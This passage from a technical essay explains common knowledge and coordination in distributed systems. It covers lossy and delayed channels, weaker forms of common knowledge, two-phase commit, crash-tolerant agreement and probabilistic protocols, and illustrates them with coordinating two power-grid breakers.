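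If neither change is possible, the designer has to give up certainty. Halpern and Moses note that, under suitable assumptions about message delivery, it is easy to design a protocol in which, if one party acts, the other very probably will too. But *A computer scientist looks at game theory* cautions that in the situations the two generals stand for, the chance that a message arrives is often hard to estimate. A loss rate that engineers measured in calm weather may be badly wrong in a storm, when operators are most likely to need to take a line out of service.

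## Joint action over channels that deliver late

The grid's second channel never loses a message, but each one arrives either immediately or after 2 seconds, and the sender can't tell which. Two seconds after the west station sends an order, it knows that the east station has received it. Over a channel that can lose messages, it would need a reply to know this. But the order's arrival isn't yet common knowledge, which the stations need in order to open their breakers at the same moment.

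### Two robots and a delay of 0 or 2 seconds

Halpern and Moses analyse such a channel using two robots, R2 and D2, which both know how the channel behaves. Suppose R2 sends D2 a message at noon without writing the time in it.

D2 knows about the message as soon as it arrives. R2 has to allow for the longer delay, so R2 doesn't know that D2 knows until 12:00:02.

Now suppose the message took 2 seconds. D2 receives it at 12:00:02 and can't rule out that R2 sent it at that very moment. If so, R2 would have to wait until 12:00:04 to be sure that D2 had it. D2 therefore can't be sure before 12:00:04 that R2 knows that D2 knows. R2 can't rule out the 2-second delay, so it can't get to the next level before 12:00:04 either. Each further "R2 knows that D2 knows" costs another 2 seconds:

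$$(K_RK_D)^k\,\text{sent} \quad\text{first holds } 2k \text{ seconds after noon}$$

Ten of these levels take 20 seconds, and a thousand take over half an hour. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the parties never reach it.

The links between runs give the same result. R2 can't distinguish a run in which its noon message arrives at noon from one in which it arrives at 12:00:02. D2 can't distinguish that second run from one in which R2 sends the message at 12:00:02 and it arrives immediately. Each such pair of links moves the sending time 2 seconds later, so at 12:00:20 a chain of 22 links leads to a run in which R2 hasn't sent the message yet.

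The problem is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If every message took exactly 2 seconds to arrive, the robots would have common knowledge of this one at 12:00:02. For this purpose, a slow channel with a fixed delay is better than a fast one with a variable delay.

Replies don't remove the uncertainty in general. Gonczarowski and Moses consider two parties whose clocks may disagree and whose messages take a fixed but unknown time in each direction. Suppose a round trip takes 3 seconds. Either party can measure that, but neither can tell whether messages take 1 second out and 2 seconds back or the reverse. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that such parties never gain any new common knowledge, however long they correspond, unless the round trip is so short that both delays must be the minimum possible.

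### No limit on delay, and very small timing errors

Many networks have no definite limit on how long a message can take. Halpern and Moses define a system with *unbounded message delivery times* by keeping NG2 from the lossy case and replacing NG1 with the weaker condition that, from any moment, any given length of time may pass without anyone receiving a message. This condition still allows every message to arrive eventually.

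The proof that messages can't create common knowledge over a lossy channel uses only NG2, so it applies unchanged to channels that deliver late. This gives Theorem 7, which states that a fact is common knowledge at time $t$ exactly when it would have been if no message had arrived by then. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) gives an independent proof of the same impossibility, based directly on the parties' histories.

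Theorem 8 applies to any system with *temporal imprecision*, roughly meaning that one party could always be running very slightly late without anyone being able to tell. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at time $t$ only if it was already common knowledge at time 0.

To see why, suppose the west station could be running a millisecond late:

1. At noon, the east station can't distinguish the actual run from one in which everything happens to the west station a millisecond later.
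2. In that second run, the west station's history at noon is the same as its history in the actual run a millisecond *before* noon.
3. These two links therefore lead from noon in the actual run to a millisecond before noon in the same run. Repeating them leads back to time 0.
4. A fact is common knowledge at both ends of a link or at neither, so the stations have no common knowledge at noon that they didn't start with.

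Halpern and Moses show that a system has temporal imprecision if there is some uncertainty, however small, about when each machine starts and how long each message takes. They argue that essentially all practical systems have it. So do groups of people. The muddy children don't all take in their father's announcement at exactly the same instant, so strictly speaking it never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses say the same of statements in a video meeting and even of a deal sealed with a handshake.

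Yet people and computers coordinate all the time. Fagin and colleagues try to resolve this paradox and stress that much depends on how one models the system. In a model that measures time in whole seconds, two breakers that open 0.05 seconds apart can count as simultaneous.

According to Halpern and Moses, the parties themselves can safely act as if they had common knowledge if nothing they ever observe could contradict that assumption. For example, when a protocol works in numbered phases and no processor ever receives a message from the wrong phase, it makes no difference to the processors whether one of them starts phase 3 slightly early. But the grid's equipment is not a party to the protocol, and it reacts to the actual gap between the breakers. No real pair of breakers can open at exactly the same moment, so the specification needs to state how long one breaker can safely be open alone.

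### Three weaker kinds of common knowledge

Common knowledge of $\varphi$ is the greatest solution of $X \leftrightarrow E(\varphi \wedge X)$, where $E$ means "everyone knows". Halpern and Moses define three weaker states by replacing $E$ with a condition that is easier to achieve and again taking the greatest solution.

| State | What replaces "everyone knows $\varphi$" | Equation | Joint action it supports |
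|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-common knowledge, $C^{\varepsilon}\varphi$ | Each party knows $\varphi$ at some point in an interval of length $\varepsilon$ that includes the present | $X \leftrightarrow E^{\varepsilon}(\varphi \wedge X)$ | All parties act within $\varepsilon$ of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge, $C^{\diamond}\varphi$ | Each party knows $\varphi$ at some time in the run | $X \leftrightarrow E^{\diamond}(\varphi \wedge X)$ | All parties act at some time |
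| Timestamped common knowledge, $C^{T}\varphi$ | Each party knows $\varphi$ when its own clock reads $T$ | $X \leftrightarrow E^{T}(\varphi \wedge X)$ | Each party acts when its own clock reads $T$ |

An infinite list of levels can't replace the equation for eventual common knowledge. If the two generals acknowledge each other's messages forever and every messenger gets through, each level of knowledge eventually holds. But because messengers can be captured, Theorem 9 implies that the generals never have eventual common knowledge, and they can't safely attack even at different times. So a designer can't prove that the parties can act just by showing that each level eventually holds.

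A fact and its opposite can both be epsilon-common knowledge, because each party needs to know the fact only at *some* point in the interval. Around noon, for example, "the approval is in force" and "the approval has expired" could both be epsilon-common knowledge with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 second. The designer can avoid this by using facts that stay true, such as "two officers had signed by 11:50".

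Each state of knowledge also has its own requirements for the channel. If every message reaches everyone between $L$ and $L+\varepsilon$ seconds after it is sent, the fact that it was sent becomes epsilon-common knowledge $L$ seconds after sending. On the grid's second channel, $L$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, so stations that act as soon as they send or receive the order will act within 2 seconds of each other.

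They can halve that gap with a timer. Halpern and Moses mention that the robots also reach $\varepsilon/2$-common knowledge, $\varepsilon/2$ seconds after the message is sent. In the grid, the west station sends the order, waits 1 second and opens its breaker, while the east station opens its breaker when the order arrives. The east station then acts 1 second before or after the west station.

If messages always arrive but can take any length of time, a message to everyone still creates eventual common knowledge, but it can't create epsilon-common knowledge for any $\varepsilon$, even a year. By Theorem 11, if a fact isn't epsilon-common knowledge at time $t$ in a run where nobody receives a message before $t+\varepsilon$, then it isn't epsilon-common knowledge at $t$ in any run with the same starting information and clock readings. Perfect clocks don't help, because an order to act at noon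 might arrive after noon.

Timestamped common knowledge is only as useful as the clocks. Theorem 12 covers three cases:

- If all the clocks always show the same time, it is equivalent to common knowledge at time $T$.
- If the clocks are always within $\varepsilon$ of one another, it implies epsilon-common knowledge at time $T$ on any party's clock.
- If all that is certain is that each clock reads $T$ at some point, it implies only eventual common knowledge.

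The next table puts these results together for two stations that do nothing until they hear of an approval.

| Channel and clocks | What the stations can have | What they can guarantee | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message may be lost | None of these states | Nothing, so neither station ever acts | Theorems 5 and 9 |
| Every message arrives, with no limit on delay | Eventual common knowledge | If one acts, the other does too at some time | Theorems 7 and 11 |
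| Every message arrives within 2 seconds, no shared clock | Epsilon-common knowledge | They act within 1 second of each other | The two-robot example |
| Every message arrives within 2 seconds, clocks within 0.05 seconds of each other | Timestamped common knowledge | They act within 0.05 seconds of each other | Theorem 12 |
| Every message arrives within 2 seconds, identical clocks | Common knowledge | They act at the same moment | Theorem 12, but Theorem 8 rules this out in practice |

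### Opening both breakers by the clock

For the grid, the best practical option in the table is to use clocks that stay within 0.05 seconds of each other. Halpern and Moses describe the kind of message this requires: the sender writes in it the time of sending and the latest time by which it will have arrived on both clocks. If the sender's clock reads $t_S$, the longest delay is $\varepsilon$ and the clocks differ by at most $\delta$, that latest time is

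$$T_0 = t_S + \varepsilon + \delta$$

Suppose the west station has two valid signatures and, at 11:59:50 on its own clock, sends the order "Sent at 11:59:50. Approved. Open at 12:00:00." The order arrives by 11:59:52.05 on both clocks. From then on, the stations have timestamped common knowledge of the approval and the plan. Each station opens its breaker when its own clock reads noon, so the breakers open at most 0.05 seconds apart.

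This is almost the same as the earlier faulty design in which the west station sends "open at noon" and then opens its breaker whatever happens. But here the order always arrives in time, so the west station doesn't need a reply.

The date isn't necessary if both stations know that the west station always sends orders at least 2.05 seconds ahead, but it is a useful check on the channel. If an order dated 11:59:50 arrives at 11:59:55, the east station knows that the 2-second limit no longer holds and can raise an alarm.

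An auditor should check several details of such a scheme:

- **What the clock figure means.** If each clock is within 0.05 seconds of *true* time, the clocks can be 0.1 seconds apart, and so can the breakers.
- **The machinery.** If one breaker's mechanism can be up to 0.02 seconds slower than the other's, the largest gap rises from 0.05 to 0.07 seconds.
- **Who checks the approval.** Only the west station should check the approval window, before it sends the order, so that the two stations can't disagree about whether the approval has expired.
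- **Cancellation.** An officer's withdrawal should go to the west station, which can cancel the order only if the cancellation is sure to arrive before noon on the east station's clock. The last safe moment to send it is 11:59:57.95. After that, both stations must go ahead.

The last of these limits is a real drawback because, for about two seconds, nobody can safely stop an action that hasn't happened yet. If the channel's longest delay were a minute, that period would last a minute.

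### All or nothing without acting together

The parts of some joint actions don't have to happen at nearly the same time. In the property sale, the bank can release the money on Monday and the land registry can transfer the title on Tuesday. Database engineers often use a protocol called *two-phase commit* for all-or-nothing actions like this. A coordinator runs the protocol, and the bank and the registry are the participants.

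1. **Voting.** The coordinator asks each participant whether it can go ahead. Before voting yes, a participant does everything that might fail. The bank sets the money aside, the registry locks the title, and each saves a record that will survive a crash. A yes vote is a promise to go ahead if the coordinator says so. A participant that can't make this promise votes no.
2. **Deciding.** If everyone votes yes, the coordinator saves the decision "commit" and sends it to the participants. If anyone votes no, or a vote doesn't arrive in time, the decision is "abort". The coordinator resends its decision until every participant has acknowledged it.

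The participants usually learn of the decision at different times. Halpern and Moses call the interval a "window of vulnerability", during which sites can have inconsistent records. An AI agent that checked both systems on Monday night would find that the buyer had paid but the seller still owned the house. It might mistake this for an error and try to correct it, so it should first check whether a commit is in progress.

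Two-phase commit can also *block*. Suppose the registry votes yes and then the coordinator crashes. The registry can't tell whether the coordinator decided to commit, in which case the bank has paid, or to abort. If the registry transfers the title, it may give away a house that nobody has paid for. If it unlocks the title, the buyer may have paid for a house that the seller can now sell to someone else. So it has to keep the title locked and wait.

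Asking the bank may help, because the bank can pass on the decision if it has heard it, or force an abort by voting no if it hasn't voted yet. But if the bank has also voted yes and heard nothing, both must wait for the coordinator to recover, because the coordinator may already have saved "commit" and told the buyer that the sale went through. Running the coordinator as several replicas that decide by majority makes this wait less likely.

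By Proposition 10, no useful protocol over a lossy channel can guarantee that if one party acts, the other eventually will. Two-phase commit guarantees only that no participant commits while another aborts, so one can commit while another waits forever. If every message eventually arrives and every crashed machine eventually recovers, the waiting ends and a decision to commit is eventual common knowledge.

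The protocol is therefore suitable when waiting is safe. A locked title is inconvenient, but the registry can unlock or transfer it later. The protocol would not protect the grid, because opening the west breaker while the east station is still waiting for the decision damages the equipment. Even in the property sale, the participants must check the officers' approval before they vote, because a bank that has voted yes can't back out if the approval later expires.

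### Punctual messages and members that crash

The problem is different when messages arrive on time but some parties may fail. In a *synchronous* system, the parties work in numbered rounds, and every message sent in a round arrives by the end of that round unless the sender or receiver fails.

Van der Meyden mentions the fair release of stock market information as an application. Suppose three servers, A, B and C, must publish an announcement in the same round if two officers have approved it. At most one server may crash, and a crashed server publishes nothing, which does no harm.

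Server A receives the approval and sends it to B and C in round 1. If A crashes partway through, the approval may reach B but not C. Server B therefore can't publish at the end of round 1, because it can't rule out that C has heard nothing. In round 2, every server that has the approval sends it to the others. There are three possibilities:

- A didn't crash in round 1, so B and C both received the approval from A.
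- A crashed after reaching only one of them. No other server can crash, so that one passes the approval on in round 2.
- A crashed before reaching either, so neither has the approval.

In every case, the servers that still work agree at the end of round 2 on whether there is an approval. They all know this because it follows from the rules of the system, so any approval is then common knowledge among them and they can publish together. The same reasoning shows that $f+1$ rounds are enough if at most $f$ servers can crash, because at least one of those rounds has no new crash.

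This works because the number of failures has a limit. Without one, B could never be sure that its message to C had arrived, and the servers would be in the same position as the two generals.

It is not obvious which servers need the common knowledge. Van der Meyden reports that Dwork and Moses, who studied crashes, required common knowledge among the servers that have not failed so far. Moses and Tuttle, who studied servers that fail to send or receive some messages, required common belief among the servers that never fail. A server that works today and crashes tomorrow belongs only to the first group. Van der Meyden proves that the common belief condition is equivalent for the two groups and that it also works for crashes. This helps because nobody can tell in advance which servers will crash.

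Deciding as early as possible can require a lot of communication and storage. In the protocols researchers usually study, each member sends everything it has heard in every round, so the amount it has to store can grow exponentially. Van der Meyden shows that, under certain conditions, members who exchange less can still decide as early as the information they exchange allows. One condition is that they don't tell one another which decisions they have made. If they do, the usual decision rule may no longer be the best. In one of his examples, a member that discovers it is faulty helps the others more by carrying on as if it weren't.

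The argument about the three servers also assumes that they all have the same list of members. *On the Complexity of Determinations* points out that standard models of synchronous computing often treat such facts as common knowledge from the start, and that a system that has to establish them needs extra rounds of synchronisation. If an administrator adds a fourth server, an auditor should ask how the other three get the updated list and whether any of them could publish using the old one.

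### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Under the usual definition, everyone must gain common knowledge at the same instant, which Theorem 8 rules out in practice. Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the definition is at fault. They define common knowledge by what each party knows when a particular event happens to *that party*, rather than by what all the parties know at one time.

Let $\psi_i$ be an event that party $i$ always notices, such as sending or receiving a message. They write $K_{i@\psi_i}\varphi$ when $\psi_i$ happens at some time in the run and party $i$ knows $\varphi$ whenever it does. If this holds for every party, the result is a new version of "everyone knows", and common knowledge again requires all the levels:

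$$E_{@}\varphi = \bigwedge_i K_{i@\psi_i}\varphi, \qquad C_{@}\varphi = E_{@}\varphi \wedge E_{@}^{2}\varphi \wedge E_{@}^{3}\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Suppose the west station sends an order only if two officers have signed. On the grid's second channel, the approval is then common knowledge, in this new sense, between the west station as it sends the order and the east station as it receives it. When the west station sends the order, it knows that the east station will know of the approval on receiving it, and so on through every level. The 2-second uncertainty doesn't matter because none of these statements depends on when the order arrives.

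The new definition requires *co-occurrence* instead of simultaneity. Events co-occur if, in every possible run, either all of them happen, possibly at different times, or none do. Suppose a fact is true in every run in which a particular one of the events happens. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the events co-occur if and only if the fact is common knowledge whenever any of them happens.

They show that the new kind of common knowledge keeps some of the important consequences of the old one, including a version of a theorem by Robert Aumann. In the original theorem, if two people start with the same assumptions about probabilities, and their current estimates of the probability of some fact are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. In the new version, one person's estimate can date from when she sent a message and the other's from when he received it, as long as the fact doesn't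 change in between. If it rains on Monday but not on Tuesday, a sender on Monday and a recipient on Tuesday can give different answers to "is it raining today?"

Their definition also shows when one party can safely commit before another has heard anything. In one of their games, the first general must commit to an attack by period 49 and the second by period 99. The first general's messages take 50 or 51 periods to arrive. If she finds out at the start that conditions are good, she can send a message and commit immediately, even though the second general won't hear from her until after her deadline. This is safe because her message is certain to reach him before his deadline. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that if a failed attack carries an infinite penalty, the generals can do no better than to commit as soon as they have the new kind of common knowledge that conditions are good and both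 can commit in time.

For approvals, this gives the designer of a staged action a precise test. It can show, for example, that a bank may safely release money hours before a land registry has heard of the sale. The earlier theorems still hold, and the test doesn't enable the stations to open their breakers at the same moment.

The result of this test depends on the choice of events. On a reliable channel, "the bank sends the notice" and "the registry receives the notice" co-occur. "The bank sends the notice" and "the registry *accepts* the notice" may not, because the approval could expire on the way or the registry could have removed one of the officers from its list. An auditor should look for anything that could make one event happen without the other.

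On a lossy channel, sending and receiving don't co-occur, since a message may be sent but never arrive. Nor can any other two events, one at each station, co-occur if they happen only after some messages have arrived. If they did, each station could act at its own event, and neither would ever act without the other also acting at some time, which Proposition 10 rules out. Gonczarowski and Moses don't consider this a shortcoming. They argue that coordination itself fails over unreliable channels, so a state that could arise over them wouldn't deserve to be called common knowledge.

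Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to their proposal. The closest is probably Bozdag and Roy (2025). *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* offers a different remedy for a similar puzzle from the philosopher Harvey Lederman. The hosts of a game show bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a randomly chosen sailboat, whose mast is 300 cm tall. Two contestants can see the stage and each other. They each win $1,000 if both press a button and the new mast is taller than 100 cm. Anyone who presses alone pays $100. The contestants don't have common knowledge that the new mast is taller than 100 cm, even though this seems completely public, because neither can judge heights exactly. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one, it might look 295 cm tall to the other, who might think it looks 290 cm tall to the first, and so on, down to 100 cm after about 40 steps.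 These steps are like the milliseconds in the proof of Theorem 8.

Bozdag and Roy keep the usual definition of common knowledge but deny that it captures what makes something public. They prefer the philosopher David Lewis's account, which is based on *reasons to believe*. The contestants' shared view of the stage gives each of them a reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, a reason to believe that the other has such a reason, and so on at every level. Someone can have a good reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false, so the chain of small errors does not undermine these reasons.

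This may well describe how two officers at the same desk come to treat an approval as settled. It is less useful for the stations, because their specification never allows one breaker to open alone. Each station must therefore rule out that possibility, and a good reason to believe that the other breaker will open isn't enough.

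## Accepting a small risk that one side acts alone

By Theorem 5, no exchange of messages over the grid's first channel can make the approval common knowledge, so stations that are forbidden ever to act alone will not act at all. Suppose the grid's owner now relaxes the specification to let one breaker open without the other, but only with a stated small probability.

### Sending several copies of one order

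The west station has two valid signatures. It sends $n$ copies of the order "Approved, open at noon" and opens its breaker at noon whatever happens. The east station opens at noon if at least one copy has arrived. Assume that the stations' clocks agree closely enough for the equipment, and that any copy that arrives at all arrives before noon. The channel loses each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so

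$$P(\text{west opens alone}) = 0.1^n$$

This is 0.001 for three copies and one in a million for six. The east station never opens alone, and neither opens without approval.

These figures are for one operation. If the stations carry out 1,000 operations with three copies each, the chance that the west opens alone at least once is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 percent. With six copies it is 0.1 percent.

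The risk is sensitive to the loss rate. If a storm raises the loss rate from 10 to 30 percent, the risk with six copies is $0.3^6 \approx 0.0007$, about 700 times the planned one in a million. Twelve copies are then needed to bring the risk back down to that level.

More actuators also add risk. If the west station has to coordinate with ten others and sends three copies to each over separate links, the chance that at least one of them receives nothing is about 1 percent. A shared radio channel may be better. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir, 2026) studies channels on which each message reaches either everyone or nobody. On such a channel, three broadcasts leave a risk of 0.1 percent, no matter how many stations are meant to receive them.

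### What an acknowledgement changes

A designer may want the west station to wait for a reply before it opens. Suppose the east station sends three acknowledgements once it has the order, and the west opens only if at least one arrives. The west can no longer open alone, but the east can, if the order gets through and all three acknowledgements are lost. The probability of this is $0.999 \times 0.001 = 0.000999$, almost exactly the earlier risk of the west opening alone. If the east waits for a further confirmation before opening, the west again risks opening alone.

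A reply does reduce the risk if it reports that no order arrived and the sender then holds back. In the example from Zamir and Moses, Alice sends Bob two messages and fires even if he replies "No". If she held back on a "No", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise from 0.99 to 0.99899. The stations can use this kind of reply if they agree when orders go out. If the east has heard nothing by 11:59, it sends three copies of "No order here", and the west opens at noon unless one of them arrives.

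| Design | Both open | West alone | East alone | Neither opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, no reply | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies, west waits for one of three acknowledgements | 0.998001 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.001 |
| Three copies, west stops if one of three "No" messages arrives | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000999 |
| Six copies, no reply | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

The last three designs each use up to six messages, and the one that waits for an acknowledgement makes by far the worst use of them. The "No" design works because the west opens alone only if two separate sets of messages fail, but its weakness is that silence counts as permission.

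Cleverer protocols probably can't improve much on these figures. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, in *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, studied two parties who each send one message per round, with each message arriving with probability $p$ and failing with probability $q = 1-p$. After $r$ rounds, the smallest achievable probability of disagreement is

$$\left(\min\{p^2+q^2,\; q\}\right)^r$$

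With 10 percent loss, this is $0.1^r$. Their problem differs slightly from the grid's, because both parties start with a preference and must act on it if they share it, even when every message fails. The formula is therefore a benchmark for the stations rather than a strict limit.

### Shared outages

Everything so far assumes independent losses. But a cut cable or a failed power supply stops every copy at once. Suppose such an outage is in progress with probability 0.001 when the west station sends its order, and that otherwise the channel loses each copy independently as before. Then

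$$P(\text{west opens alone}) = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.1^n$$

| Copies | Independent losses only | With the shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001999 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 12 | 0.000000000001 | 0.001000 |

No number of copies gets the risk below 0.001. The "No" messages don't help either if the outage blocks both directions.

A second route can lower this minimum risk. If each route has a 0.001 probability of an outage and carries six copies, the risk falls to about one in a million. This figure assumes that the routes fail independently, which two cables in the same trench would not do.

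The west station can also check the link before it sends the order. Suppose outages last about 1,000 seconds and begin about once in a million seconds, so the link is down 0.1 percent of the time. The east station sends a routine signal every second, and the west sends the order only if it has just received one. If at most 10 seconds pass between that signal and the last copy of the order, only an outage that begins in those 10 seconds can do harm, and the chance of that is about 0.00001. Unlike an acknowledgement, this check doesn't shift the risk to the east station, because the east has no order to act on yet.

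### When the risk is worth taking

Whether 0.001 is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Let the gain be 1 if both breakers open and 0 if neither does, and let $D$ be the damage if one opens alone. If the east station will open with probability $p$, then opening is worth $p - (1-p)D$ to the west. This is at least zero when

$$p \ge \frac{D}{1+D}$$

For $D = 999$, the threshold is 0.999. With $n$ copies, the expected gain over the whole operation is $1-(1+D)\times 0.1^n$, so three copies break even, four give a gain of 0.9, and six give 0.999. With the shared outage, however, the risk is always slightly above 0.001, so the expected gain is negative for any number of copies. The owner has to fix the outages or leave the line in service.

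If leaving the line in service also causes a loss, $L$, the threshold falls to $(D-L)/(1+D)$. With $D = 999$ and $L = 9$, the threshold is 0.99.

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses the same threshold for two generals and also analyzes whether the first general should wait for a confirmation. If each message fails with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting multiplies the expected gain by $1-\varepsilon$, which lowers it whenever the plan is worth carrying out.

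That comparison assumes that an attack by either general alone is equally bad. Suppose instead that the damage is 999 if the west breaker opens alone but only 99 if the east one does. If the west sends three copies of the message and acts without waiting for a reply, the expected gain is zero. If it waits for one of three acknowledgements, the gain rises to $0.999 \times (1 - 100 \times 0.001) \approx 0.90$. Waiting moves most of the risk of acting alone from the sender to the receiver, which is useful when the receiver would do less damage.

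Expected value is a reasonable guide when only equipment that the owner can replace is at risk. If people might die, a regulator is more likely to set a maximum probability that applies however large the gain.

### How confident a station has to be

When a specification allows no exceptions, a station must know that the preconditions for an action hold before it acts. Zamir and Moses looked for an equivalent requirement for conditions that only have to hold with a given probability. Their main result, Theorem 6.2, is that a party's *average* degree of belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. This is true whenever the party's information determines whether it acts, as it does for the stations.

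Alice's original protocol, in which she fires whatever Bob replies, shows how the average works.

| Bob's reply | Probability | Alice's belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" arrives | 0.891 | 1 |
| The channel loses the reply | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" arrives | 0.009 | 0 |

The average is $0.891 + 0.099 + 0 = 0.99$, which is the probability that Bob fires with her.

If a specification requires 95 percent success, a station that acts only when it is at least 95 percent confident will meet it. But the station doesn't need to be that confident every time, or even usually. Zamir and Moses construct systems in which success has probability $p$ but the party's belief reaches $p$ arbitrarily rarely. For example, with $p = 0.95$, a party could be 94.95 percent confident in 99 percent of cases and certain in the rest.

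A party's belief must rarely be well below the requirement when it acts. If success has probability at least $1-\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the party's belief is at least $1-\varepsilon$ when it acts. In a design that achieves 0.999999, stations are therefore at least 99.9 percent confident at least 99.9 percent of the time when they act.

Operators can use this to test the loss model. If the west station logs its calculated confidence each time it opens, the average should match the fraction of those operations in which the east opened too. If the average is 0.999 but the east opened only 98 percent of the time, the station is using the wrong model.

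### An adversary who chooses the losses

Sending copies does not protect against an attacker who controls the channel, because blocking every copy guarantees that the west station opens alone. Varghese and Lynch designed their randomised protocol for this case. It relies on a secret random number instead of on the chance that messages get through.

Suppose the breakers may open only if the west station has two signatures and the east station has confirmed that its yard is clear. The protocol, which *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* sets out in detail, then runs for $R$ rounds:

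1. The west station picks a key, a whole number from 1 to $R$, with each equally likely.
2. In every round, each station sends the other everything it knows, including the key if it has it and its own *level*, which starts at 0.
3. When a station receives a message, it sets its level to one more than the highest level it has heard from the other station.
4. After the last round, a station opens if it knows the key, its level is at least the key, and both preconditions hold.

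If every message arrives, both stations reach level $R$ and open, whatever the key is. The attacker can stop the levels from rising but can't make them differ by more than one, because each station's level is at most one more than a level the other has already reached.

With ten rounds, the attacker's blocking might leave the west at level 4 and the east at level 5. Both sides then open if the key is 4 or less, and neither opens if it is 6 or more. The east opens alone only if the key is exactly 5, which has probability 0.1. The same reasoning applies wherever the attacker cuts the channel, so the probability of disagreement never exceeds $1/R$.

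The stations need to encrypt their messages, because an attacker who learned the key in time could block messages at the right level. The limit also applies to each attempt separately, so with 1,000 rounds, an attacker who gets 100 tries has a 9.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

No protocol can do better against such an attacker. Varghese and Lynch proved that the worst-case probability of disagreement is at least $1/(R+1)$ if a failed precondition at either station must keep both breakers shut. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this bound to $1/R$, which the protocol achieves exactly. The reason is that a station's willingness to open can grow only slowly with its level. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability of disagreement:

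- A station at level 0 has heard nothing. For all it knows, the other station's precondition has failed, so it must never open.
- A station at level 1 can't rule out that the other is still at level 0 and will stay shut. It may therefore open with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- Each further level adds at most another $\varepsilon$, for the same reason.
- If every message arrives, both stations reach level $R$ and must open for certain. So $R\varepsilon \ge 1$.

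Reducing the risk therefore takes much longer against an attacker than against random losses. If losses are independent, three copies reduce the risk to one in a thousand, and six reduce it to one in a million. Against an attacker, reaching those levels takes a thousand rounds and a million rounds, respectively. If each round lasts a hundredth of a second, that is 10 seconds and nearly three hours.

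The protocol also works less well than sending plain copies when there is no attacker. On the channel that loses 10 percent of messages, the levels rise in about nine rounds out of ten. After 1,000 rounds they are near 900, and the stations stay shut about 10 percent of the time because the key is higher than the levels. Sending each message three times within a round mostly fixes this.

A weaker attacker may be much easier to guard against. If at least one of the two messages gets through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound shrinks to a constant times $3^{-R}$, but they don't give a protocol that reaches it.

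### Common p-belief

Common knowledge also has a counterpart for the stations' confidence in each other. A fact is *common p-belief* in a group if everyone gives it probability at least $p$, everyone gives probability at least $p$ to everyone doing so, and so on at every level. Morris and Shin credit Monderer and Samet with introducing the idea in 1989. Like common knowledge, it has a fixed-point form. If a fact is common p-belief, everyone gives probability at least $p$ to its being common p-belief.

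When the west station sends three copies of the order and at least one arrives, the approval is common 0.999-belief. Both stations are certain of the approval, and the west gives probability 0.999 to the order having arrived. That probability stays at 0.999 at every level of belief about the other station's beliefs, instead of shrinking to $0.999^2$, then $0.999^3$ and so on, because every level depends on the same event. If at least one copy has arrived, all the levels hold together.

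Endless acknowledgements do much worse. Suppose each station automatically confirms every message it receives until the channel loses one. The station left waiting can't tell whether the channel lost its last message or the reply to it. The first is always more likely, with probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.53 on the grid's channel. Morris and Shin use this to show that the generals never reach common p-belief for any $p$ of one half or more, even when many messages arrive and produce a high level of mutual knowledge.

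They conclude that people or systems that decide for themselves at the last moment need common p-belief, and the electronic mail game shows how their coordination can fail without it. If these decision-makers have a finite number of options and would coordinate under common knowledge, then common p-belief is enough for some $p$ below 1. Machines that follow fixed rules don't need it, because a designer can choose the rules with the best overall result.

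Accepting a small risk isn't enough when the options form a continuous range. In Morris and Shin's example, two generals in peacetime want to meet somewhere along a street, at one end if it is dry and at the other if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Each does best by standing at a weighted average of the places where the other might be. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the first general's dry-day and wet-day positions. The second general's positions are then only $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$ apart, and the first general's best responses to those are $(1-2\varepsilon)^2\Delta$ apart. This distance must equal $\Delta$, so for a small positive $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ must be zero, and both generals ignore the weather. Two independent AI agents choosing how far to adjust a power flow might face the same difficulty, whereas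 agents deciding whether to open a breaker have only two options.

### A solution or a different problem?

Morris and Shin describe the two generals paradox as "resolved" for anyone who wants to maximise expected gain. They think the original analysis is flawed because it demands perfect coordination, when a bad outcome hardly matters if its probability is small enough. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* introduces its randomised protocol differently, with the words "the solution is to change the problem".

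The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. For an algorithm designer, a solution must meet the specification in every run, so a procedure that nearly always works meets a different specification. A decision theorist wants a defensible account of what to do under uncertainty, and would find it strange to call the generals' problem insoluble when sending six messengers and attacking is plainly sensible. Morris and Shin acknowledge that computer scientists typically want guaranteed minimum performance rather than the best average.

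A more radical argument is that common knowledge is never attained in practice. Anyone with the slightest doubt about whether a fact is common knowledge doesn't have common knowledge of it, and nobody is ever completely certain about a real message, clock or colleague. People and machines still coordinate, so they must rely on something else. If this is right, the impossibility theorem has little bearing on real systems.

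The premise is hard to dispute, but it applies to ordinary knowledge as well, since the control server in version one "knows" that two officers signed only if the analysis ignores the possibility of forged signatures. Lost messages are common, so an analysis of version two can't ignore them in the same way. The theorem is therefore still useful to the designer, because it shows that the specification for version two must state an acceptable probability that one side acts alone, and that more messages can lower this probability but never to zero.

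### Evidence for the number

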